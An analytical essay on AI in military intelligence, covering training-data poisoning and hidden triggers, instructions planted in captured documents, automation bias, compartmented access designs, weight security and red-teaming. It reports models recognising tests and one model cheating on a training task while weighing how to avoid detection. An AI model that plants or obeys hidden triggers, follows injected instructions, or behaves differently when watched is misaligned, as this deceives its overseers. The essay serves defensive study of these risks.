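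DFRLab also tested whether a model had absorbed Russian propaganda. It gave an open-weight Llama model the opening of a 2023 article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the test could not show whether newer models have absorbed them.

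Repeating an article is also very different from giving bad advice on cue. The best evidence on planted behaviour comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it.

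The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, yet they worked about as well as they did in a model trained on a twentieth as much text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Summaries often overstate this result. DFRLab writes that 250 documents can compromise "very large" and highly capable models and that only a complete retraining can fix them. But the Llama model that DFRLab used is about thirty times the size of the largest one in the study. The 250-document attack only made models produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data gradually weakened this behavior. They didn't test whether such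 a trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive.

An adversary would want something subtler, such as a model that describes troop movements as routine whenever a report mentions a certain exercise. The nearest result is from an older study cited by Souly and colleagues, where 100 planted examples during fine-tuning were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. In Souly and colleagues' own fine-tuning test, a model learned to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. This matters to an agency like NGA, which trains commercial models on its own reporting. If a double agent had supplied some of those reports, the agency itself would have approved them as training data. Souly and colleagues note that there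 is less research on the practicality of attacks on fine-tuning data than on that of attacks through the public web.

A model trained on poisoned data seems to the official to work well until the trigger appears in a prompt, and ordinary tests won't include the trigger. An adversary needs less knowledge of the system to plant the hidden behaviour than to use it, because using it requires knowing that the ministry chose a model trained on the poisoned data and that the trigger will reach the prompt. To reduce the risk, developers can filter their data and continue training on clean text, and testers can search for triggers.

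### Instructions hidden in collected documents

A language model processes its whole prompt as a single run of text, so it may follow an instruction contained in a retrieved document. In the border case, a file on a captured laptop could include an instruction for any AI summarising it to leave out the field hospital. The analyst would get a normal-looking summary that doesn't mention the hospital. The danger is greater when the model is an agent that can send messages or change files.

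A foreign state that suspects an intelligence service will steal its files can write some of them to mislead the AI model that the service uses to read them. Isolating the service's network offers little protection, because the service itself brings the files inside. Knowing which model will read the files and roughly what its standing instructions say would help the foreign state, because wording that works on one model often fails on another.

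Developers have trained models to ignore such instructions and built filters to catch them, with mixed success. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The repaired Go programs failed in much the same way. A ministry can limit the damage by not letting the model act on what it reads and by having someone read the original document when a summary matters.

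### Why the person may not catch the error

All these attacks still have to get past the analyst and the duty officer. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this is easier than official assurances imply. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. These radiologists were trained specialists looking at the original image, whereas the duty officer has less information to check a suggestion against.

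A little knowledge of AI does not protect people either. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An adversary might therefore find it easiest to mislead an officer who has taken only a one-day course.

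In a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University argues that generative AI is a "co-author of analytic reasoning" because it influences how analysts frame a question and which hypotheses they consider, so the problem starts before anyone checks an answer. In the border case, if the software's first draft is about what kind of exercise is under way, the analyst may check every fact in it without reconsidering whether it is an attack. Pfaff adds that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts under time pressure may accept them uncritically. Her article includes no measurements, but it is consistent with the radiologists' results and with the Israeli officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each name.

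Her remedies include recording which parts of a product came from AI, requiring dissenting analyses, and using several models alongside human judgement. But using several models helps only if they don't share the same error. Public models often give the same wrong answer, and they may also have drawn on the same planted page.

Three matching reports look the same on the analyst's screen whether or not they are independent, but they should affect her judgement differently. Suppose she considers an attack and an exercise equally likely, and each of her three tools reports "exercise" 80 per cent of the time when there is an exercise and 20 per cent of the time when there is an attack. One report of an exercise raises the odds of an exercise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of more than 98 per cent. If all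 three tools relied on the same web page, their reports count as one, and the probability is only 80 per cent. If the adversary would have planted that page whether it was planning an attack or an exercise, the reports are not evidence for either, and the probability is still 50 per cent.

### Do more sensors defeat deception?

Scholars disagree about who gains as states add sensors and AI. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that better sensors and data processing are making nuclear forces much harder to hide. A mobile missile launcher has to escape satellites, radar and listening posts at the same time, and software that combines their data can detect contradictions between them. On this view, a rubber tank fails as a decoy because its heat, radio traffic and tracks must also match a real tank's.

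Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, disputes this in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI can help the side that hides as much as the side that searches, because the hiding side can use it to plan deceptions and create false signals. Even a state with excellent sensors might then be unsure it had found all of a rival's missiles. This could be reassuring for nuclear deterrence, because a state that can't be sure of destroying every missile has good reason not to try.

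Goldfarb and Lindsay reach a related conclusion from economics in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as lowering the cost of prediction. As that cost falls, good data and people who can judge what matters become more valuable, because prediction needs both. They expect adversaries to attack the data and the judgement. This fits the methods above, most of which corrupt data, and automation bias, which weakens judgement.

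The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as a successful deception. Suppose an adversary can fool each of four independent sensors 30 per cent of the time. It will fool all four less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴), which supports Lieber and Press. But it will fool at least one of them 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), leaving the analyst to resolve a contradiction while the brigades are moving. An adversary would therefore find it hard to make the neighbour certain of something false, but more sensors may give it more chances to make the neighbour hesitate for a day.

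The sensors also have to be independent, and AI may make them less so. Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining types of data, such as images and text, resisted attacks to a degree in some studies, but in others researchers fooled them by attacking every type of data at once. A ministry that feeds its satellite images, intercepts and news reports into a single model gets the comparison that Lieber and Press rely on, but an adversary then has one model to study instead of three teams of analysts.

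## Separating data, models and users into compartments

A ministry that puts all its intelligence into one model gives a thief or a disloyal employee a single place to look. Intelligence services have long limited such losses by dividing secrets into compartments, each open only to people who are cleared for it and need it for their work. If the neighbour in the border case keeps satellite images in one compartment and spies' reports in another, a clerk with access to only one can't sell the other.

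In the United States, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" before seeing a classified document. Need to know means the person's work requires the information, so a general with the highest clearance can't read a spy's reports out of curiosity. Whoever holds the document can check these requirements once, before handing it over, because the contents are the same for every reader.

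A language model's answer may combine facts from fifty files, and it carries no security markings. If the model read those files when it answered, software can list them and give the answer the strictest marking among them. No such list exists for what the model learned in training, which is spread across billions of weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, warn that an organisation's access controls can break down completely if it fine-tunes one model on data from separate compartments and then lets people with different permissions use that model.

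### Harmless facts that become secret together

A base's food orders, a list of cancelled leave and a bridge's repair schedule may each be unclassified, but together they may show which unit is about to depart, when and by which road. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, the American order on classification, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that meets the usual standard for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal.

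This rule is hard to apply in advance. A thousand documents contain 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so nobody can check them all. In the past, few people read enough of the documents to find a dangerous combination by accident. A model can find one in a minute for anyone with permission to read the separate items, and checking permissions document by document won't prevent that. A ministry could use software to check finished answers for revealing combinations, but the software would need a description of the secret to recognise it.

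### One question, four designs

In the border case, suppose compartment X holds the satellite images and compartment Y holds reports from a spy in the other state's railway service. His latest report says that ammunition trains will reach the border on Thursday. An analyst with access to X but not Y asks the ministry's AI when the three brigades could be ready to attack. If the Thursday date ends up in her assessment and the other state steals the assessment, the spy may be caught.

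The ministry could give everyone the same model but have software retrieve only the documents that each user may see. If an analyst may see the satellite images but not the date, the model receives only the images, from which it might estimate that the brigades need two weeks. She can't extract the date with a clever question, because the model never received it. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes defence suppliers taking this approach. Brian Raymond, who runs one of them, Unstructured, says it lets analysts retrieve only what their job function allows.

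Filtered retrieval depends on correct labels. If somebody copied the date into a summary marked X, the software will retrieve it. Shared conversations are another problem, because if a colleague with access to Y joins the chat and asks about trains, the answer also appears on the original user's screen. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software use only content that all the users in an interaction may see. Microsoft has built this rule into Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

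With retrieval alone, the model also learns nothing from the secret files, so it may handle an agency's vocabulary and writing style less well. To fix this, the ministry could train a separate model for each compartment. The X model would contain no trace of the Thursday date, but it would have less training data.

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024), in *DOMBA*, measured this loss of performance with film reviews and recipes in place of secret files, treating each of 50 films and ten kinds of dish as a compartment. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely word fragments a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A separate model had a perplexity of 27.9 on new recipes of the kind it had trained on, against 15.6 for a single model trained on all the recipes. For film reviews, the figures were 54.2 and 41.6. The experiment used a small model from 2018. A modern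 model starts with far more general knowledge, so it might lose less.

The number of separate models can also grow quickly. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of access, and an analyst with access to four of those compartments needs either four models that can't combine what they have learned or one model trained for that exact combination.

Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model, reduce the number of models needed. The ministry trains one adapter on each compartment, and software loads the permitted adapters when a user logs in. Ten compartments need only ten adapters, and the ministry can remove a compartment by deleting its adapter. The analyst would get the shared model with the X adapter, and the date would stay in the Y adapter.

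*AdapterSwap* (2024) tested this on public web text, with each website as a separate category. On text from a restricted site, a Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 2.4 with the matching add-on and 15.2 with the best of the other add-ons. For a Mistral model, the figures were 1.9 and 28.2. Users without permission therefore got much less benefit from the restricted text, though a gap in perplexity doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

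Separately trained add-ons can interfere with each other when software merges them for an analyst with several permissions. *PermDoRA* (2026) studies merging based on a user's access rights, but it tests for leaks statistically and offers no formal privacy guarantee. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *PERMIT* that fixed partitions like these scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply.

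The remaining design trains one model on everything and puts a filter between the model and the user. This design gives the best answers to people with full access. When the X analyst uses it, the filter may block a sentence about ammunition trains but let through one saying that the brigades "could be ready by the weekend". The second sentence contains no secret words, but its date comes from the spy. She has no reason to suspect this, and may copy the sentence into an assessment marked X.

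Segal and colleagues showed how much a model trained on every compartment's data can memorise. They planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each compartment's training data. The trained model rated only about one in 23,000 phrases of the same length as more likely than the planted one in the recipe experiment, and about one in 270 million in the film experiment. A model that had memorised nothing would have rated about half of them as more likely. Bhatt and colleagues describe output filters as probabilistic, meaning that they make a leak less likely but don't rule it out.

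Putting the access rules in the model's prompt takes even less work but gives weaker protection. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several rules interacted. Newer models follow instructions better, but users can still try to talk them out of it.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid these trade-offs with a method that changes the model's internal calculations according to the user's permission level, so that the model withholds part of what it has just read. On a set of about 16,000 documents modelled on a hospital's files, with four roles and four levels for each, 0.0 to 2.5 per cent of answers disclosed something the user shouldn't have seen. That would be impressive for a hospital, but it may not be good enough to protect a spy's identity. At the 2.5 per cent rate, somebody who asked 40 questions would have a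 64 per cent chance of getting at least one leak, if the leaks were independent.

DOMBA trains one model on half of the compartments and a second on the rest. For each next word fragment, it uses the lower of the two models' ratings, so a secret that only one model has learned remains unlikely to appear. Further training then restores the material that the user is allowed to see. Its perplexity on recipes was 16.9, close to that of the model trained on everything, and about one phrase in seven ranked above the planted one. But it must run two models for every answer, and it requires two groups of compartments with no secrets in common, which may be hard to arrange in a service where half the compartments concern the same crisis.

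| Design | How the Thursday date could reach the X analyst | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, filtered retrieval | A mislabelled file, or a chat shared with somebody cleared for Y | The model learns nothing from secret files |
| Separate model for each compartment | Y material in X's training data | Less training data for each model, and many models |
| Add-on weights | The wrong add-on, or Y material in X's | Merging add-ons for people with several permissions |
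| One model with output filters | Any rewording that the filter misses | Anyone who steals the weights has every compartment |

Filtered retrieval looks like the best default for a ministry. Its failures come from labels and permissions, which people can inspect and correct, whereas nobody can inspect what a model's weights have memorised. One drawback is that a model never trained on secret data stays close to the public version, which makes an adversary's surrogate more accurate.

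### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to go further than retrieval by setting up secure sites where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the safeguards an American defence official described. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would measure how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

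The article presented this as the first known sign that suppliers of language models might train on classified data. It may not have been the first, since the NGA had said in 2025 that it was training commercial models on its own reporting.

These safeguards mostly protect the data from the supplier and the outside world. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed to a risk inside the department. If the whole department used one such model, it could show secrets to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Security officers call this spillage. The Greek news site MyPortal gives the example of a spy's name reaching uncleared users. Mehta is describing the fourth design without a reliable filter. The Pentagon could avoid most of the problem by training an add-on for each compartment,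 but the official's account didn't include separating users this way.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the training has begun, but the list of suppliers has changed since March. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System moved months earlier and that its users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* adds that Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and Reflection have signed similar agreements.

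Having several suppliers makes it harder to cut the Pentagon off from AI, and an adversary can no longer study one model and assume it is the one the Pentagon uses. But if each supplier trained its own model on the same secrets, there would be several sets of weights to guard and several companies' staff to clear. The switch also shows a weakness of putting secrets into weights. When the supplier changes, files in a retrieval system can stay where they are, but training has to start again on the new model, and someone has to make sure every copy of the old model is deleted.

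### Isolated networks

All four designs assume that outsiders can't reach the system. Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* reports that the American military uses classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, and unclassified ones mostly for administration.

Isolating a network keeps out attackers who have only an internet connection, but people can still carry malicious material in. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence service had got malicious code onto classified American networks in 2008 through an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop. AI systems need regular deliveries of new weights, software and documents, which create more opportunities for malicious material to enter an isolated network. The ministry can reduce the risk by using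 equipment that lets data travel in only one direction and by checking each delivery on a separate machine first. Neither precaution would catch hidden instructions for the model in a captured document.

Separation also makes AI tools less convenient. An American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents or connect the tool to an inbox. A fully isolated system would probably be more restrictive. As the gap between government and commercial tools widens, officials are more tempted to take questions home to a commercial chatbot.

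### Protecting the weights

Weights that have learned from secret files need at least as much protection as the files. The best-known standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND list 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery, break-ins and tampering with hardware. They define five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

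1. an amateur with about $1,000
2. a professional with about $10,000
3. a criminal group or an insider, with about $1 million
4. a normal operation by a leading state's cyber force, with about $10 million
5. a top-priority operation by such a state, with up to $1 billion.

A defence ministry has to plan for the last two security levels, since foreign states have the most interest in its model weights. Nevo and colleagues thought that the fifth level would take years of further work and help from governments. Their less demanding recommendations include keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, and providing everyone else with an interface that passes questions and answers but not files.

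Companies have since adopted some of these measures. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because the weights are much larger than the answers a model sends out. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than eleven days, which gives the defender time to notice, while an answer of a few kilobytes would leave almost instantly. The limit protects add-on weights less, since an add-on a hundredth of the model's size could be copied in under three hours. For a ministry that uses a public base model, the add-on is the only part that contains secrets.

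### Suppliers' staff and logs

A compartment has to include the engineers who keep the system running. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of records on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told him that under the terms, company engineers are "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting systems.

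OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits on the use of its models are easier to enforce because the models run only in the cloud and its cleared personnel stay "in the loop". Outlook Business reports in *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* that OpenAI also runs and updates classifiers, programs that check whether the military is keeping to those limits.

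Having a classifier check users' questions and engineers investigate its alerts may be a good way to prevent misuse, but it conflicts with need to know. The classifier has to read each question it checks, and an engineer who investigates an alert may have to read the question too. The two aims are easier to reconcile if the classifier runs inside the same compartment as the question and passes on only a warning. A cleared government officer could then decide whether the engineer needs the text. Engineers can usually make routine repairs using invented questions, without seeing real ones.

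Logs should be compartmented as well. If analysts from X and Y share a log, it becomes a compilation of both, and anyone who can search it can find connections that the original files kept apart. The simplest protection is to delete logs sooner. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.7 million users, a year of exchanges took up about 510 gigabytes. If exchanges were deleted after 30 days, a thief would find about 42 gigabytes.

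But defenders need old logs to find out what an insider took or to spot a slow series of probes. An adversary that ran one probe a month would be almost impossible to detect in 30 days of records. Agencies may also have a legal duty to keep logs, as they did with the chats in TeleMessage's archive. A sensible compromise would be to delete the text of most exchanges early and keep only a record of who used the system, when, and which files the software retrieved. That record would still reveal what an office was working on, but much less about what its staff thought.

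### AI that decides what is secret

Compartments work only if documents have the right labels, and the Pentagon now plans to use AI to help label them. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a small-scale deployment will start within six months. If it goes well, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, in which an official first decides that something is secret.

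An Air Force notice from August says that hundreds of officials with this authority use dated programs, which leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also reports a backlog of about 140 million printed pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with mislabelled documents and information that doesn't reach the people who need it. He also warned that software could make mistakes faster than people, and that an adversary might obtain wrongly released information through an ally with weaker security.

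If software marked, hypothetically, one page in 10,000 too low, 14,000 pages in the backlog alone would be exposed. Human reviewers might do worse. But an error in an original classification decision also spreads, because later documents copy their markings from it. A retrieval system that relies on those markings would show all of those documents to people who shouldn't see them.

Wallin also mentioned the compilation problem, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from documents that officials released one at a time. Faster declassification would give the adversary more documents to combine. ACME might help if it compared each document with what is already public before release, which no human reviewer has time to do. The Pentagon didn't immediately answer questions about which AI models the pilot will use. The choice matters because a tool that can explain why something is secret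 would be useful to a spy.

### What compartments hide from analysts

Feinberg complains in his memo that current procedures trap "vital data in stovepipes", an old objection to compartments. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa, and then that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, both men helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

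The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) argued that "need to know" assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and called for agencies to replace it with a culture of sharing. The objection applies strongly to AI, because finding connections across many files is one of the main reasons to use it. The News International reports that Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS calls this a Catch-22, because too much data creates a security threat and too little makes the tools less effective.

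The border case shows how compartments can lead analysts to underestimate a threat. Suppose an attack has a prior probability of 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, and that the satellite images and the spy's report are independent and each double the odds. The X analyst and her counterpart in Y, each with one piece of evidence, both arrive at odds of 2 to 3, or 40 per cent, and conclude that an attack is less likely than not. Somebody with both pieces would arrive at 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. An adversary who knew where the ministry draws its compartments could spread its preparations across them so that no analyst confined to one compartment sees enough to worry.

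Sharing data too widely has also led to leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a classified network that gave her access to far more than her work required. A leaker with access to a model trained on all those cables could have learned what they contained without reading them. The White House's order to share data and models across agencies will therefore make it more important how agencies separate data, models and users.

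As a compromise, European police forces searching each other's DNA databases first learn only whether there is a match, and have to ask for the details. In the border case, software with access to both compartments could detect that the images and the railway report concern the same three brigades, and alert the officer in charge of Y that an analyst in X has a related question. He would then decide whether to admit her or give her a version of the date that doesn't point to the railway service. That would have helped in 2001 only if the officer had answered promptly. It also requires one system that can read everything, so the ministry would have to give that system the fewest users and its strongest protection.

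## Red-teaming, and the rules that call for it

Compartments limit what an adversary can steal, but a ministry needs other methods to find out whether its warning software can be fooled. One is to use a red team, a group that plays the adversary to find a system's weaknesses. Armies used such groups long before they had AI.

Red-teaming is harder to replace for AI than for conventional software, where engineers can read the rules and work out what the software will do. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a neural network's behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers acting together, so nobody can predict it by inspecting the code.

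Ordinary tests can also miss what a system has learned. CNAS describes an agent that developers trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and when testers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A warning model trained on years of autumn exercises might have learned to dismiss military activity because it happens in autumn. Tests would not reveal this unless one of them included an autumn attack.

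### How an exercise runs

The ministry first decides how much access the red team gets. In the border case, it could give one team the system's weights and another only a public model and published doctrine. The first team will probably find more flaws, but the second better shows which flaws a foreign state could find. If only the first team succeeds, guarding the weights is the priority.

The team then writes scenarios. Each one needs a correct answer fixed in advance and the files the system would receive, such as images, intercepts and last year's report. Some of the files should be genuine, because analysts who know every file is a trap will reject everything and look more careful than they are.

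Scoring should track whether each of the software's errors affects the decision. Suppose the team submits 40 doctored files and the software misjudges 20 of them. Analysts correct 12 of those assessments and the duty officer stops another three, so five bad assessments affect a decision. Testing the software alone would give a failure rate of 50 per cent, which is the figure engineers need. The minister needs the failure rate for the whole system, which is 12.5 per cent.

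A perfect score in red-teaming is weak evidence that a system is secure. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It could be far higher for a method the team didn't think of.

Engineers might then repair the system by filtering the input or training the model further, or the ministry might require an analyst to open the original image. After the repair, the red team should repeat its old attacks and design new ones with full knowledge of what changed. The new attacks matter more, because the repaired Go programs and many published defences against hidden instructions stopped old attacks but not adapted ones. The team should also rerun ordinary cases to check whether the repair makes the system reject genuine reports.

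CNAS recommends another kind of exercise, which assumes that the model is working against its operators. Red-team members take the model's place, with the powers it would have, such as reading and sending emails, and look for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. Because this tests the safeguards rather than one model's behavior, the findings should stay useful for longer when the supplier replaces the model.

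### What public programmes have tested

The Pentagon has tried red-teaming with large groups. Its Chief Digital and AI Office reported in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models on summarising medical notes and giving medical advice. They found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise shows that a large group can find many possible problems, but not how many of them are serious. Military medicine is also very different from warning of an attack.

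SABER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to build a model red team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield vehicles, both ground and air, with physical, cyber and electronic methods. Public descriptions of the programme cover its plan but not the weaknesses found.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran the TrojAI program to detect hidden triggers in AI models. NIST gave research teams batches of trained models, some with planted triggers, and scored how well the teams' software identified which models had them. An agency inspecting a commercial model doesn't know in advance whether it contains a trigger, so when the software finds nothing, the agency can't easily tell whether the model is clean or the software missed a trigger. The NSA's AI Security Center, established in 2023, publishes security guidance but has not published a red-team result for a decision-support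 system.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described tests in which it hid instructions in material that an AI agent read. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. After red-teamers, some of them from the institute's British counterpart, designed new attacks for the model under test, the best one worked 81 per cent of the time. An agency that had bought the agent based on the first figure would have greatly underestimated its vulnerability to such attacks.

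The British institute also supported a public competition in 2025 that drew about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 60,000 of them, or roughly 3 per cent, succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance, an attacker who made 100 would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A foreign state could make that many attempts by flooding the web with pages, but not by planting one file on one laptop.

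Neither institute's test included an analyst or a duty officer. These programmes also test whether a system can be made to misbehave, so they do not cover an adversary who only wants to predict its behaviour.

### A test of anticipation

A system can work exactly as designed and still be easy to predict. To measure how predictable its system is, the ministry could invent several hundred crises and write two versions of each, one with the full file, including the secret reports, and one with only what the opposing state would know, including its own troop movements.

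The ministry would then randomly split a pool of experts into two groups. Both would get the public version of each crisis and the published doctrine, but only one would get a public AI model to experiment with. Each group would submit its forecasts of the real system's recommendations before anyone ran the system.

The groups' results should be compared with a baseline. If the system recommends leaving the alert level unchanged in 70 per cent of the crises, somebody who always forecasts no change will be right 70 per cent of the time without any insight. Suppose that over 100 crises the experts without the public model are right 74 times and those with it are right 80 times. The model has then added only six percentage points, much less than a comparison with a coin toss would suggest.

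Those six points might also be luck. Suppose only one group was right in 20 of the crises, and it was the group with the model in 13 of them and the other group in seven. If the model were useless, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 26 per cent of the time. With 400 crises and the same proportions (52 to 28), it would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. The test therefore needs hundreds of crises, far more than a normal wargame has.

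The forecasts should be probabilities, since an adversary will take bigger risks when it feels certain. The Brier score penalises misplaced certainty by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always gives the base rate of 70 per cent averages 0.21. Experts who are right 74 per cent of the time but always claim to be 99 per cent sure do worse, averaging about 0.25.

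The ministry should run the real system several times on each crisis, because its answers vary from run to run. The repeated runs would show the highest accuracy any forecaster could achieve.

Repeating the test with one secret added at a time would be the most useful part. If the group's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent with the standing instructions, but to 90 per cent with a month of logs, the ministry knows to protect the logs first. The ministry could also ask the groups to forecast the duty officer's decision, which is what an adversary cares about.

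Nobody appears to have published such a test, though an agency may have run one in secret. Payne's nuclear games come closest, but they didn't involve a customised government system. A university could run a harmless version by adapting an open model with a private set of documents and challenging outsiders to predict its advice. This wouldn't settle how predictable the Pentagon's systems are, but it would provide some evidence of how much fine-tuning and private documents hinder prediction.

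### When a model notices the test

Red-teaming relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as in real use, which is doubtful for recent models. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's tests for harmful behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

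Even the 80 per cent may be too low, because it counts only what the model stated. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It suggested that two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, suspected a test more often than their written answers showed. Anthropic also found a case in which Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection. Because the translation is only partial, the method is better at raising suspicion about a model than at ruling it out.

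The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. CNAS wants the government to build environments that closely resemble national security systems and operating conditions, as the military already does for cyber exercises. For the border case, that would mean realistic file formats, dull reports about unrelated units and a crisis that unfolds over days. Such tests are expensive to build, though, and an analyst could mistake an invented report for a real one.

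Evaluation awareness can also mislead an adversary that runs experiments on a public model. If the model recognises that a crisis is invented and recommends more restraint than it would in a real one, the adversary may expect too much restraint. CNAS notes that there has been little research on whether military settings change how models misbehave, so neither side can say how large the effect is.

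Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which offers another check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require suppliers to make this reasoning readable and faithful to how the model reached its answer. But CNAS warns that if buyers reject any model whose reasoning mentions deceiving someone, developers have an incentive to train the model not to write about deception. The model might still deceive people without leaving that evidence. An agency should therefore treat alarming reasoning as useful information and not automatically cancel the purchase, though that would be hard to explain to a legislator.

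### Vetting a model like a person

Intelligence services have experience with trusted insiders who behave well under examination. Graves recalls that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, and that Robert Hanssen also spied for Moscow for over two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. Both understood how their employers checked on them. She argues that a model with access to secrets and some influence over analysis is in a similar position, even though it has no human motive for betrayal.

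Graves proposes that agencies employ AI counterintelligence officers. They would track which files each system reads and which assessments it influences, and would look for differences between its routine work and its work in a crisis. She would also have agencies recheck models from time to time, as they do cleared staff. If a model later proved unreliable, the officers would work out which past judgements to reopen, since repairing the model would not correct an intelligence estimate that a president had already read.

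Her comparison also shows what testers can do with a model that Ames's employers couldn't do with a person. They can copy it, pause it, ask it the same question a thousand times and examine some of its internal activity.

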